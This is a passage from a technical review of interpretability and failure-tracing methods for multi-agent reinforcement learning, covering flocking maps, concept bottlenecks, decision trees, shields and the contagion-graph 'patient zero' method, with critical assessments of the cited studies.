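The policy's input lists the predators from nearest to farthest, so the input jumps at a Voronoi boundary, where two predators swap places in the list. An untrained network's output would usually jump there too, so the gradient is weaker evidence than it looks. Mapping an untrained network would show how much of the gradient is due to training.

The distances are better evidence because they describe where the prey went. The comparison with the rule-based models is less informative because those models mainly describe how flock members react to each other, and Mi and colleagues don't explain how they adapted them to include predators.

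Prey agents could produce the same result by simply turning away from the nearest predator. Each would keep going until another predator became the nearest, which happens at the boundary. Many prey doing this would end up along the same few lines and look like a group, even if they ignored each other. Mi and colleagues conclude that the agents implicitly learn the geometry of their environment, but this simple rule could explain the results without such learning. Researchers could test this by putting a single prey agent among the predators to see whether it still settles on a boundary, or by programming agents with only the fleeing rule to see whether they flock.

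Mi and colleagues found that prey stay aligned once the predators are gone but don't move closer together, so alignment and cohesion may have different causes. The fleeing rule wouldn't explain this alignment. The prey may instead share a preferred compass direction. They all run the same network, and each one's input includes its own heading, so the network could steer them all the same way without any of them observing the others. If so, an agent given a false reading of its own heading would move in a different direction from the rest.

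The prey behaved differently in a space with walls, where they swirled in a circle. To separate the effect of the walls from that of the predators, the researchers set each prey agent's input to show the nearest predator at exactly the agent's own position. The swirling continued, and the critic's estimate of future reward was lower near the walls. The lower estimate explains why the prey avoid the walls, which carry a penalty, but not why they circle instead of stopping. The false input is also ambiguous, because the network receives the same zeros when a predator is missing.

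### Robots filling a shape

Mi and colleagues also applied the map to a cooperative task in which robots spread out to fill a star or the letter B. They mapped the critic's value estimates instead of the policy's actions. For the star, the highest values were in the empty centre at first and moved towards the edge as robots filled the centre. The pattern was similar for the letter B, even with noise added to the robots' observations.

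These results are less surprising than the flocking. A robot earned a reward only if it was inside the shape, avoided collisions and was well placed relative to its neighbours and the empty cells around it, so one would expect the critic to give high values to empty parts of the shape. Showing the robots' actions would require a separate map, because the critic doesn't choose them.

Both tasks suit the method because the agents move in a plane and position matters most. Even so, the map leaves out much of a prey agent's input, which contains at least 41 numbers. These include the agent's own speed and heading, which the map has to hold fixed while it varies the position, so a virtual agent facing north could produce a different map from one facing east.

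Other tasks have no such plane. The gantries on Interstate 24 can't move, so a map would have to use their inputs, such as traffic speed and density, as its axes. With ten values for each of the four traffic measurements and five possible limits at the next gantry, there are 50,000 situations, or 500 maps of 100 points each. A computer could produce these maps quickly, but a person would struggle to read them, and some would show combinations that never occur. Each map would also describe only one gantry's response, so an engineer would still need to simulate the whole row to see how a slowdown spreads.

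### The same pattern from different causes

Biologists have long faced the problem that different causes can produce the same group pattern, so a video of a flock would not be enough to identify the cause. *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (2012) found in an evolutionary simulation that prey evolve to swarm if many moving targets confuse the predator. *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack* (2013) explores the selfish herd hypothesis, in which each animal tries to keep others between itself and the predator. Fleeing towards a Voronoi boundary is another possible cause.

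A model can reproduce a group's behaviour even when its rules for individuals are wrong. For *Multi-scale Inference of Interaction Rules in Animal Groups Using Bayesian Model Selection*, Mann, Perna and colleagues (2013) filmed groups of three, six and twelve prawns in a ring-shaped tank, where the prawns gradually came to swim in the same direction. A model in which every prawn reacts to all the others reproduced this pattern, but the real prawns reacted to those nearby. The best of eleven models also gave each prawn a memory of recent encounters. Mann and colleagues therefore treat reproducing the group pattern as necessary but not sufficient for a correct model.

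The "force maps" that biologists make from recordings can also mislead. These maps show how an animal changes its movement on average depending on where its neighbours are. *An examination of force maps targeted at orientation interactions in moving groups* (Mudaliar and Schaerf, 2023) tested them on simulated groups with known rules. The maps recovered the general form of the alignment rules but overestimated the distance at which those rules applied. Related plots of neighbours' headings showed areas of strong alignment even when the simulation had no alignment rule.

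The Agent Response Map avoids part of this problem by querying the policy directly, which researchers can't do with a prawn, instead of averaging recorded movements.

### A policy small enough to read

Foraging agents can have policies simple enough to plot, which allows a more complete explanation of a group pattern. *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera et al., 2026) trained agents to find targets they couldn't see. Each agent was rewarded only for the targets it found itself. It could see whether another agent was ahead of it and whether that agent had recently found a target. At each step, it either continued straight or turned in a random direction, so its whole policy was a table of probabilities.

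The researchers trained separate populations with different visual ranges. In one setting, where a target remained available to the others after one agent had found it, behaviour switched at a range of about 6 steps. Agents with a shorter range searched much as they would have done alone, while those with a longer range kept turning until they saw a successful agent and then headed straight for it. The longer-range agents also began to cluster and found more targets.

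A simple mathematical model explains why. Following others becomes worthwhile when it takes less time on average than searching alone:

$$T_{\text{collective}} < T_{\text{alone}} \approx \frac{1}{2r\rho}$$

Here r is the distance at which an agent collects a target and ρ is the number of targets per unit of area. With r = 0.5 and 100 targets in a 50-by-50 space, searching alone takes about 25 steps. Agents that follow others find a target sooner when they can see farther. When a found target became unavailable to everyone, following was less useful, and agents switched to following at a longer visual range.

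The model reproduces the boundary between the two behaviours only roughly, and one of its lengths differs with the density of targets. But the explanation connects the reward, the learned policy and the group pattern, and the researchers tested it by changing the visual range. It also shows how a seemingly harmless change could affect a real fleet, since drones retrained with longer-range sensors might start to cluster even though the reward is the same.

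### Finding strategies in recordings

Most policies are too complicated to plot in this way. Another approach is to look for joint strategies in recordings of what the agents did. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses an episodic memory, a network that stores events and sequences of events as explicit patterns. Each event contains the agents' actions and the time. The memory merges a new event with a stored one if they are similar enough, and otherwise stores it as a new pattern.

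The method then divides an episode into short intervals, averages the stored events in each, keeps the actions shared by at least two agents and merges repeats. In one StarCraft II mission with four tanks, this reduced 254 time steps to a table of 26 rows, such as "north" for steps 37 to 48 and "attack enemy 2" for steps 61 to 68. In a user study, participants rated the explanations for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. Overall agreement in these ratings was 86.67% for a simple battle and 83.33% for the longer mission, but these figures don't measure how well participants understood the agents.

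*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) improved the memory and added a much stronger test, in which the agents follow the explanation as a script. The method extracted a strategy from 1,000 recorded battles between two teams of four tanks: move away from the enemy, spread out, advance, then attack the enemies one at a time in the order 1, 4, 2, 3. Tanks following this script won 93.2% of battles, compared with 93.7% for the original QMIX policy. Removing the spreading out cut the win rate to 19.8%, while smaller changes to the early moves reduced it to 88.1% and 69.9%.

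This is good evidence that the script contains what the team needs to win this battle, and that spreading out is essential. But the original policy responds to what each tank observes, while the script lists the same actions at the same times whatever the tanks observe. The script can work almost as well here because the battle has little randomness. The test appears to cover only this battle, not the study's two tasks where objects start in random places. The script also doesn't show why the tanks attack enemy 1 first. Perhaps it is usually the closest or the weakest, in which case a different starting position would change the order. The researchers suggest adding information about the situation in future work.

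In the user study for MEASE, 31 people watched ten recorded games with and without explanations. Median ratings were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. One question was whether the explanation contained accurate information, which participants could judge only from the video. They didn't have to predict what the tanks would do next.

Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua (2025) include some of the missing context in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. Their PEIM framework keeps a recent history of each agent's decisions and the input features that influenced them, then searches these histories for patterns. They tested it on trained agents in SMACv2, a version of SMAC with more random starting conditions. PEIM helped them identify individual behaviour, such as fleeing and choosing targets, and joint strategies, such as grouping and focused fire.

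Knowing which features influenced a decision brings the explanation closer to a cause, but a label such as "focused fire" still covers several possibilities. Each unit might attack the weakest enemy it can see, or it might copy its teammates, and recordings of the two could look identical. An engineer could distinguish them by changing which enemy is weakest, or by hiding the teammates from one unit, and checking whether that unit's target changes.

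### How patterns form during training

Some patterns have their explanation in the training process. Take the crossing cars B and C, which save six seconds only if exactly one goes and lose four if both do. Let p be the probability that B goes and q the probability that C goes. On average, B saves 6 − 10q seconds by going and 6q by waiting. A standard model of learning, the replicator equation, increases the probability of an action in proportion to how much better it does than average:

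$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,(6 - 16q)$$

C's equation is the same with p and q exchanged. If both cars start at exactly 50%, both probabilities fall to 37.5% and stay there, which saves an average of only 2.25 seconds. But if chance makes C slightly less likely to go, B learns to go more often, so C learns to wait. The cars end up saving the full six seconds, with B always going first. If chance had instead made B slightly less likely to go, C would always go first. The reward doesn't explain why B has priority, because it treats both cars alike.

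The replicator equation comes from evolutionary biology and describes learning without its randomness. Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, showed that a version of Q-learning follows similar smooth equations more and more closely as it averages over larger batches of experience. Practical training is noisier. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead model each agent's network weights θ as part of a linked, noisy system:

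$$\theta^{B}_{\text{next}} = g_B(\theta^{B}, \text{experience with } C) + \text{noise}$$

The noise comes from random exploration, chance events in the environment and the random selection of training data. It can make two runs with identical settings produce different results. Rudd-Jones and colleagues therefore analyse the actual runs to see whether training settles down, cycles or behaves chaotically. This variation between runs matters for safety because an explanation of one trained team may not apply to the next team trained with the same code.

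Division of labour can arise in a similar way. Lovett and Fu (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, studied identical competitors that each choose a position and share the resources around it. In the simplest version, all N competitors can remain together at the average position of the resources only if

$$\sigma > \sqrt{\frac{N-2}{N-1}}\;\sigma_B$$

where σ is how far each competitor's influence reaches and σ_B is how widely the resources are spread. For three competitors, the reach has to be at least 71% of the spread. Below this, they separate, and at still shorter ranges they may chase each other in a cycle or split into a pair and a loner. For two competitors, the threshold is zero, so they never separate. Agents trained by Q-learning showed the same sequence of patterns. The formula predicts when specialists will appear, but which agent takes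 which role can depend on where they start.

In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) studied when coordination forms and breaks down. Agents on a grid all had to reach the same goal, using one shared network that also received each agent's identity. Coordination was stable on small, sparsely populated grids, while agents jammed on larger or more crowded ones. Between these conditions, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed during training, for example with 18 agents on a 24-by-24 grid.

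When Yamaguchi removed the agents' identities, the three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the instability, because without them each agent's surroundings stop drifting as the others learn. The experiment shows that identities matter, but this explanation is doubtful. Agents without identities still learn, so each agent's surroundings should still change. The boundaries between the regimes also depend on thresholds that Yamaguchi set at the 60th percentile of the results, so a different set of grids could move the boundaries.

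## Can the agents' networks be read, or built to be readable?

Most of the methods so far test a policy from the outside by changing what an agent observes or which teammates it has. Researchers who want to understand the network itself either build policies that people can read or train whatever network works best and then examine it.

Poupart and colleagues argue for examining trained networks, which they call direct interpretability. They say readable designs are hard to scale to many agents, often perform worse and can fail to capture emergent behaviour. Direct methods also work on existing systems that nobody can redesign. The main argument for readable policies is that an explanation only approximates an opaque network, while a readable policy is what controls the agent.

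### Policies built from named concepts

A concept bottleneck splits a policy into two parts. The first part estimates a list of concepts that people have named, such as "there is a car on my right". The second part chooses the action and receives only these estimates:

$$\text{observation} \;\rightarrow\; \text{concept estimates } \hat{c} \;\rightarrow\; \text{action}$$

The idea comes from image classification, where a network might estimate the joint spacing in a knee scan before grading the arthritis. Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, applied it to MARL. Their training loss adds the errors in the concept estimates to the usual loss for reward:

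$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda \sum_j \text{error}(\hat{c}_j, c_j)$$

The weight λ sets how much accurate concepts matter. The true values c come from the simulator.

An engineer can overwrite a concept and see what changes. In the three-car standstill, reading the concepts would show only that each car is waiting for the one on its right. If the engineer sets A's concept "there is a car on my right" to false, A crosses, which clears the road to C's right, so C crosses, and then B does. Changing one value in one car frees all three, which shows that the cars were waiting for each other in a loop.

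*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) describes similar tests in a set of games called Melting Pot. In one game, two cooks share a kitchen with a full set of equipment on each side, so they can work together or separately. Grupen overwrote all of the estimates each cook's policy had made about its teammate. The reward collapsed for a pair in which one cook fetched tomatoes and the other handled the dishes, but it did not fall for a pair in which each cook worked alone on one side.

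Grupen then overwrote the concepts one at a time. The cooperating cooks relied only on which way their teammate was facing. When Grupen trained new policies without this concept, the cooks relied instead on whether their teammate was holding soup. Agents that depend on a single cue may cope badly with an unfamiliar partner.

The test can miss coordination that doesn't require agents to observe each other. Elsewhere in the thesis, Grupen trained pursuers that couldn't see their teammates but still coordinated by always approaching their target from different sides. The test wouldn't have changed their behaviour, because they had no information about each other to overwrite.

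Overwriting an agent's concepts about itself tests whether the agent is "lazy". Doing so lowered the reward when the agent was productive but didn't change it when the agent never moved. As with leave-one-out scores, though, a productive agent can look lazy if a teammate takes over its work.

In Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, Grupen linked interventions that had similar effects. The links suggested that agent 1 was watching agent 4 and the pollution level, so that it could collect apples where agent 4 had left to clean the river. When Grupen disturbed either of those concepts, agent 1 collided with agent 2 and both lost reward. These collisions would explain why the two agents' rewards rose and fell together under intervention. That pattern had looked like cooperation, but Grupen found no link between the two agents' concepts about each other. Similar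 effects don't prove that one concept depends on another, but a recording of the game supported this account.

### Correcting concepts on real robots

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a similar design at about the same time and tried it on small wheeled robots. The robots play a game of tag in which defenders with learned policies try to stop scripted attackers from reaching a goal. The concepts are each attacker's direction and distance, whether it is in tagging range, which attacker to pursue, and which strategy the attackers are following.

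One version of the policy uses only these concepts. Another leaves out direction and distance but lets the network pass on some unnamed numbers as well. The table shows how often the defenders won:

| Setting | Named concepts only | Some concepts plus unnamed numbers | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 83% | 51% | 19% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 74% | 55% | 16% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 78% | 32% | 31% |
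| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| Real robots, with corrected concepts | 95% | 0% | not applicable |

On the real robots, the policy without concepts did better than the concept policies only because it had learned to drive in circles and tag constantly, whatever the attackers did. The concept policies did badly because the real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, which made many of their concept estimates wrong. When a program supplied the correct concept values at every step, the policy with only named concepts won 19 of 20 games instead of 5.

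This shows that the fault was in the part of the network that estimates concepts, not in the part that chooses actions. It would work as a repair only where something can reliably measure the correct values, which is much harder on an open road than in a laboratory.

Partial corrections gave mixed results. Correcting only direction and distance raised the win rate to 80%, but correcting range and target as well lowered it to 60%. That difference of four games could be due to chance.

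Zabounidis and colleagues also checked in simulation that the concepts affect behaviour as their names suggest. Forcing the strategy concept to "left" made the defenders move left, and forcing the range concept to "in range" made them try to tag far more often.

### Concepts that the network discovers

Named concepts require someone to know in advance what matters. Other researchers interpret concepts that the network has found on its own.

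Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put 16 such concepts in the mixing network used in value decomposition. Each concept k has a probability pₖ of being active, which blends two estimates of value. The team's value is a weighted sum of the results, plus a term f that depends only on the state:

$$\hat{Q}_k = p_k Q_k^{\text{active}} + (1-p_k)\,Q_k^{\text{inactive}} \qquad Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_k \alpha_k \hat{Q}_k + f(s)$$

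They report average win rates nearly 20% higher than leading methods on the hardest SMAC maps, though their method was not the best on every map. The agents don't use the mixing network after training, so these concepts can help explain how training divided the credit, but not why a unit acts as it does.

It is also unclear what the concepts mean. Ge and colleagues describe how an expert could correct a wrong concept, but they don't name the 16 concepts or report results from corrections. In their main example, a unit's contribution becomes strongly negative once it dies, although a dead unit can't do anything to harm its team.

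Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, put discovered concepts in the agents themselves. Their method, ELV, is meant to help agents that can each see only part of the environment. It works in four steps:

1. Each agent's memory of its observations and actions feeds 16 concept slots. Each slot blends a "present" pattern and an "absent" pattern according to a probability.
2. A network compresses all the agents' slots into a summary of the whole situation. During training, it has to reconstruct the true state from this summary, which encourages the slots to hold information that is useful to the team.
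3. Each agent weights its slots by their relevance to the summary and by how they combine with its teammates' slots.
4. A final linear layer turns the weighted slots into Q-values.

With the same mixing network as QMIX, ELV outperformed QMIX in two versions of Level-Based Foraging and on the hardest SMAC maps. Cutting the foragers' range of sight from eight cells to two hardly changed ELV's final reward but substantially reduced that of a rival method.

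Step 2 may explain much of this. ELV's equations use every agent's slots during execution as well as training, which implies that the agents must share them. If so, ELV's agents can get information that only their teammates can see, which gives them an advantage over agents that act only on their own observations. A fleet of drones sharing slots this way would also need a reliable radio link to use ELV.

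### Does the label match the concept?

Sun and colleagues labelled ELV's slots by measuring how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each part of an agent's observation, then matching each part to a different slot. On a map with three units against five enemies, this gave labels such as "enemy 3" and "teammate 1". Next, they forced one slot at a time to be absent or present for ten battles. The unmodified policy won all ten.

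| Slot's label | Win rate with slot forced absent | Win rate with slot forced present |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| The unit itself | 0% | 60% |
| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Teammate 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

The experiment shows that the policy uses some of these slots heavily, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. All five enemies are of the same type, yet disabling the slot for enemy 3 loses every battle, while disabling the one for enemy 5 loses only three. The units may have learned to attack in an order that makes enemy 3 important, or the "enemy 3" slot may contain other information that the policy needs. The matching procedure would give each part of the observation its own slot even if every slot mixed information from several parts.

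In a second, more relevant check, Sun and colleagues followed the "enemy 1" slot through one battle. The slot's activity fell when that enemy moved away, rose when it came back and dropped sharply when it died. This fits the label, but the check covers only one slot, one agent and one battle. If the enemies move as a group, a slot that tracks any one of them could show much the same pattern until enemy 1 died. Moving enemy 1 while keeping the others in place would be a better test.

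ELV also scores how much each unit depends on each teammate. In the main example, one unit at first depends almost equally on its two teammates, and later 54% of its dependence is on one of them. This difference is small, though Sun and colleagues call it a clear asymmetry.

Even concepts that are named from the start can carry hidden information, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose there is a car on A's right. Under log loss, a standard error measure for yes-or-no concepts, an estimate of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.010 and 0.90 gives a loss of 0.105. Grupen's cooking agents used λ = 0.1, which would shrink the difference to less than 0.01. A's network could therefore learn to output 0.99 for fast cars and 0.90 for slow ones with almost no increase in loss, and the second part of the policy could act on the difference. An engineer would see "there is a car on my right" in both cases and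 would not know that speed had affected the decision.

Rounding such estimates to 0 or 1 would remove this hidden signal, and any fall in reward would show how much the policy had relied on it. Unnamed numbers, like those in Zabounidis and colleagues' second version, are harder to control. The researchers reduced the numbers' correlation with the concepts, but this doesn't reveal what else the numbers contain.

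### Does readability cost performance?

The published comparisons suggest that concept bottlenecks do not reduce performance and may improve it, contrary to Poupart and colleagues' general warning. Grupen and colleagues report that their policies performed as well as ordinary ones, while Zabounidis and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both report better results in simulation.

However, most of these comparisons also gave the readable policy extra help. In the tag game, the concept policies learned from hand-designed labels that the opaque policy did not receive. ELV gives its agents an extra reward for exploring, and without it they got stuck in poor strategies on one of the hardest maps. To measure how readability itself affects performance, researchers would need to train the opaque policy to predict the same labels, or give it the same exploration reward.

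The loss in performance is clearer when the list of concepts is incomplete. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed direction and distance from the policy that used only named concepts, its win rate in two-against-two games fell from 83% to 23%. This supports Poupart and colleagues' concern about emergent behaviour, since designers who don't expect a fleet to start moving in convoys won't include a concept for convoys.

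### Decision trees for a whole team

A short decision tree avoids the labelling problem when it tests measured quantities. If a tree tests whether the nearest car is within 20 metres, that is exactly what the policy uses. But a short tree has to leave things out, and trees extracted one at a time may leave out the same thing. If the networks driving cars A and B can each give way to the other car, each car's tree can omit that rule because the other car's network will avoid the crash, but when both trees replace the networks, neither car gives way.

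Milani and colleagues designed MAVIPER to prevent this by growing all the agents' trees together. While building one agent's tree, it predicts the other agents' actions from their trees instead of their original networks. It also concentrates on situations where the interaction between agents matters most. In their tests, MAVIPER produced the better-coordinated teams.

Short trees also make it possible to check a team automatically. If each of the three cars at the junction has a tree with eight endpoints, there are only 8³ = 512 combinations of endpoints. A program could search them all for the one where every car waits for another. This search becomes impractical for large teams or long trees. Grupen also notes that researchers have not extended tree-based methods to complex observations such as images, where testing a single pixel would be of little use.

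### Examining a trained network

Direct interpretability relies on tools that researchers developed mainly for image and language models. Three of them are:

- Probes: small classifiers that try to predict a fact, such as whether C is about to move, from the activity inside A's network.
- Activation patching: copying internal activity from one run of the network into another to see whether the output changes.
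- Sparse autoencoders: additional networks that rewrite the internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each has a single meaning.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Patching tests whether it does. For example, an engineer could take the activity in A's network from a run where B gave way and copy it into a run where B did not. If A now goes, the copied activity affects the decision. Someone still has to name the features from a sparse autoencoder, which is the same problem as with ELV's slots.

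Some results come from systems with more than one player. Poupart and colleagues point to probes that gave insight into AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Grupen examined AlphaZero's networks without the search that normally helps it choose moves, and found failures that the search had hidden. Grupen also mentions earlier studies of MARL agents that used the agents' internal activity to predict future outcomes, or plotted how it clusters.

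Most of what Poupart and colleagues describe for teams is a proposal. They suggest finding agents with similar roles by analysing the mixing network, editing a trained policy to remove dangerous behaviour, and steering a swarm so that its members spread out over several sites. To steer it, they would add a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity, a method that has changed an agent's goals in other research. They don't test any of these ideas on a team. They also warn that such tools can produce convincing but false explanations, and that there are no known correct explanations to check the results against.

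In a team, patching isolates one agent's response for only one time step, as does changing an agent's input. Parameter sharing makes analysis easier because an engineer can study one network instead of 50.

### Messages between agents

Some agents learn to send each other messages, which are often numbers with no agreed meaning. A message counts as communication only if it depends on what the sender observes or plans, and changing it affects what the receiver does. Suppose B sends "3" whenever it is about to go. If an engineer replaces the 3 with a 7 and C drives exactly as before, the engineer can learn something about B from the message, but the message has no effect on C.

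Agents can also signal through movement. Grupen studied three pursuers chasing a faster target, and measured how much one pursuer's action reveals about another's next action:

$$I(a_{i,t};\; a_{j,t+1})$$

Pursuers trained with Grupen's method reached a score of 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 bits for the alternatives, and their score rose as they became slower relative to the target. They could catch a target moving at twice their speed, while pursuers trained with the alternatives failed once they slowed to 80% of the target's speed.

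As with transfer entropy, however, a common cause could raise the score, since both pursuers are chasing the same target. A more direct test of whether a pursuer uses its teammate's position as a signal would be to show it a false position for that teammate.

One way to make messages readable is to train agents to send what a person or a language model would say in the same situation. Poupart and colleagues suggest using language models for communication between agents and tracing which words affected a decision, but note that these models are opaque.

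Readable words can also mislead. B might send "you go first" and C might go, but only because C has learned to go after any message from B. An engineer could test for this by replacing the message with "wait for me" and checking whether C still goes.

### A shield with explanations

Engineers can also leave the policy opaque and make only its safety limits readable. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a probabilistic shield, which calculates the risk of taking action a in state s over the next h steps:

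$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

Here risk(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of an accident that any policy could achieve from the next state s′ in the remaining steps. The shield blocks any action whose risk is above a chosen threshold. If every action's risk is above it, the shield allows only the least risky one.

A shield is normally a huge table of states and permitted actions. Rieder and colleagues explain it with three levels of small trees. Suppose a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle and the shield won't let it keep its speed:

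1. The first tree shows that the situation is critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
2. The second shows that only braking is safe, because the distance is less than 5 metres.
3. The third shows what would happen otherwise. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be 2 metres away after one step, and even braking will then lead to a collision within two more steps.

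In a simulated three-lane motorway where the car could change its speed, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield needed 555 nodes. With the hierarchy, the first tree had 57 nodes and the second-level trees averaged 45 nodes each. In the simplest motorway, the first tree and the single tree both had 7 nodes.

The first two levels match the shield exactly, so their explanations are faithful to it. But in the three-lane motorway, the car crashed a few times during training, even with a threshold of zero, because the shield's model of the world was slightly wrong. The trees also don't explain why the policy chooses one permitted action over another. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes and did not test whether people understood the trees.

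All their experiments have only one learning agent. Other researchers have built shields for several agents, but those shields would be harder to explain. When the paths of B and C cross, either car may go, but not both, so "B may not go" is the wrong explanation. The right one has to mention what C is doing. The table would also grow quickly, since three cars with 1,000 possible states each have a billion possible combined states.

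A shield against collisions would not prevent the three-car standstill either, because stationary cars don't collide. Someone would have to add another rule, such as a 30-second limit on how long a car may wait at an empty junction.

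## Where did a failure start, and how did it spread?

The first agent to look unstable in a failing team is not always the faulty one. Suppose a faulty motor makes car C creep half a metre forward at the junction. B's path crosses C's, so B brakes hard, and A then brakes for B. A monitor that detects sudden changes in behaviour would flag B first, and an engineer who trusted it would inspect B instead of C.

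Shefin and colleagues call the agent where a failure started "patient zero". A teammate can show instability before patient zero does, either because it is more sensitive or because small errors are growing quickly at that moment. Their method therefore flags the first agent that looks unstable, then checks whether the instability came from a teammate.

### Flagging an agent

Stage 1 measures how easily a small change in an agent's observation would disturb its policy. It starts with a cost that is low when the agent is sure of its preferred action a*:

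$$J_i(o) = -\log \pi_i(a^* \mid o)$$

Here o is agent i's observation, and π is the probability that its policy gives to a*. The method changes the observation by a small amount η and compares the new cost with a straight-line forecast based on the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = J_i(o+\eta) - \bigl[J_i(o) + \nabla J_i(o)\cdot\eta\bigr]$$

The Taylor remainder is the difference between the actual cost and the cost the gradient predicts. Suppose B has a 90% probability of waiting, so its cost is 0.105, and the gradient predicts that a slight shift in C's position would raise the cost to 0.115. If the shift actually lowers the probability of waiting to 55%, the cost is 0.598 and the remainder is 0.48. B is then in a fragile state, where a tiny sensor error could change its decision.

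The method first records the usual range of each agent's remainders in episodes without faults. It then flags any agent whose remainder goes well beyond that range, and treats the first agent flagged as the provisional source.

### Tracing the source

Stage 2 uses a critic that estimates one agent's future reward from the state and everyone's actions. To find out how C affects B, the method treats the negative of B's Q-value as a cost. It then calculates the first derivative g, which is how steeply this cost changes with C's action, and the second derivative H, which is how that steepness itself changes. It combines them like this:

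$$D_{BC} = g^{\top} H\, g$$

If C's action is a single number, such as its speed, this is g²H, which has the same sign as the curvature H. Suppose the slope is 3 and C's speed rises by half a unit. With no curvature, this would add 1.5 to B's cost. A curvature of +2 makes the increase 1.75, and a curvature of −2 makes it 1.25. B's situation therefore amplifies C's deviation when D is positive and dampens it when D is negative.

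Each teammate j of the flagged agent i then gets a score:

$$I_{j \to i} = \sum_t \omega_t\; \mathbf{1}\{D_{ij}^t > 0\}\;\bigl|\mathcal{L}_j^t - \text{usual } \mathcal{L}_j\bigr|$$

The sum covers only the steps with amplification in a short period before the alarm, and ω gives recent steps more weight. The teammate with the highest score becomes the new suspect, and the search repeats from there. It stops when no teammate has a noticeable influence or when it returns to an agent it has already visited.

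The result is a contagion graph with an arrow from each influential agent to the agent it disturbed. Each arrow is labelled with the average strength of the influence, the percentage of steps at which the influence was both strong and amplifying, and the time between the two alarms. Each agent is labelled with the number of steps for which its policy stayed unstable.

The graph's accuracy depends on the critic's accuracy. Of the two training algorithms tested, MADDPG gives each agent a suitable critic, but HATRPO does not, so the researchers fitted an extra one to recorded episodes afterwards. In both cases, the derivatives describe how the critic's estimates change, which may differ from what would happen in the environment.

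### An episode with five agents

In one Simple Spread episode with five agents, Shefin and colleagues attacked agent 3 from time step 5 to 8. The first alarm came from agent 1 at step 7. The remainders of agents 0 and 2 rose but stayed below their thresholds, while agent 3's remainder stayed fairly low throughout the attack. Stage 2 examined the last five steps up to the alarm, found that agents 0, 2 and 3 had influenced agent 1, and correctly traced the failure back to agent 3.

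Agent 3 probably looked calm because the attacks in these experiments replace an agent's actions but not its network, which is all that stage 1 examines. A much simpler test would be to compare each agent's recorded actions with those its policy would have chosen. Agent 3 should stand out at step 5. Shefin and colleagues do not compare their method with any other way of finding the source, so it is unclear how much the derivatives add in such cases. The derivatives could be more useful if agent 3 had a faulty sensor, because its actions would then match its policy.

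The printed formula for I doesn't fully account for this episode either. It scores agent 3 by how abnormal agent 3's remainder was and leaves out how strongly agent 3 affects agent 1. The description of the episode mentions weighting by that strength, so the program may have used a different formula.

### How often the method finds the source

The experiments used 500 episodes for each version of Simple Spread and 100 for StarCraft II, where three units fight three enemies. The correction rate below covers only the cases where stage 1 flagged an affected teammate before the source.

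| Task | Algorithm | Stage 1 alone | Correction rate | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft II | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

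Most of the combined accuracy of 88.2% to 99.4% comes from stage 1. The first agent flagged was usually the source, and stage 2 added 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points.

The paper's text gives correction rates of up to 76.9% in StarCraft II, but the highest rate in its table is 70.8%. The reported accuracy of 88.2% for MADDPG in StarCraft II is also lower than the other figures imply. Stage 1 was wrong in 16% of cases, and correcting 70.8% of those would bring the accuracy to 95.3%. The correction rate may leave out a common kind of error, or stage 2 may have overturned some correct answers.

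In Simple Spread, instability lasted longer after an attack on an agent at a moment the method had marked as critical than after the same attack at a moment marked as robust in 71.3% to 82.4% of comparisons. In StarCraft II, the figures were only 54.5% and 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, so the arrows in a contagion graph deserve less trust there.

The method assumes that each failure has a single source. The three-car standstill has none, because each car is waiting for the next. If the traceback started at A and followed the loop correctly, it would go to B and then C, stop because C leads back to A, and identify C as the source. If it started at B, it would identify A. Even when a failure has a single source, the graph doesn't show that the team would have succeeded without the source's deviation, which has to be tested with a counterfactual replay.

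### Choosing what to test

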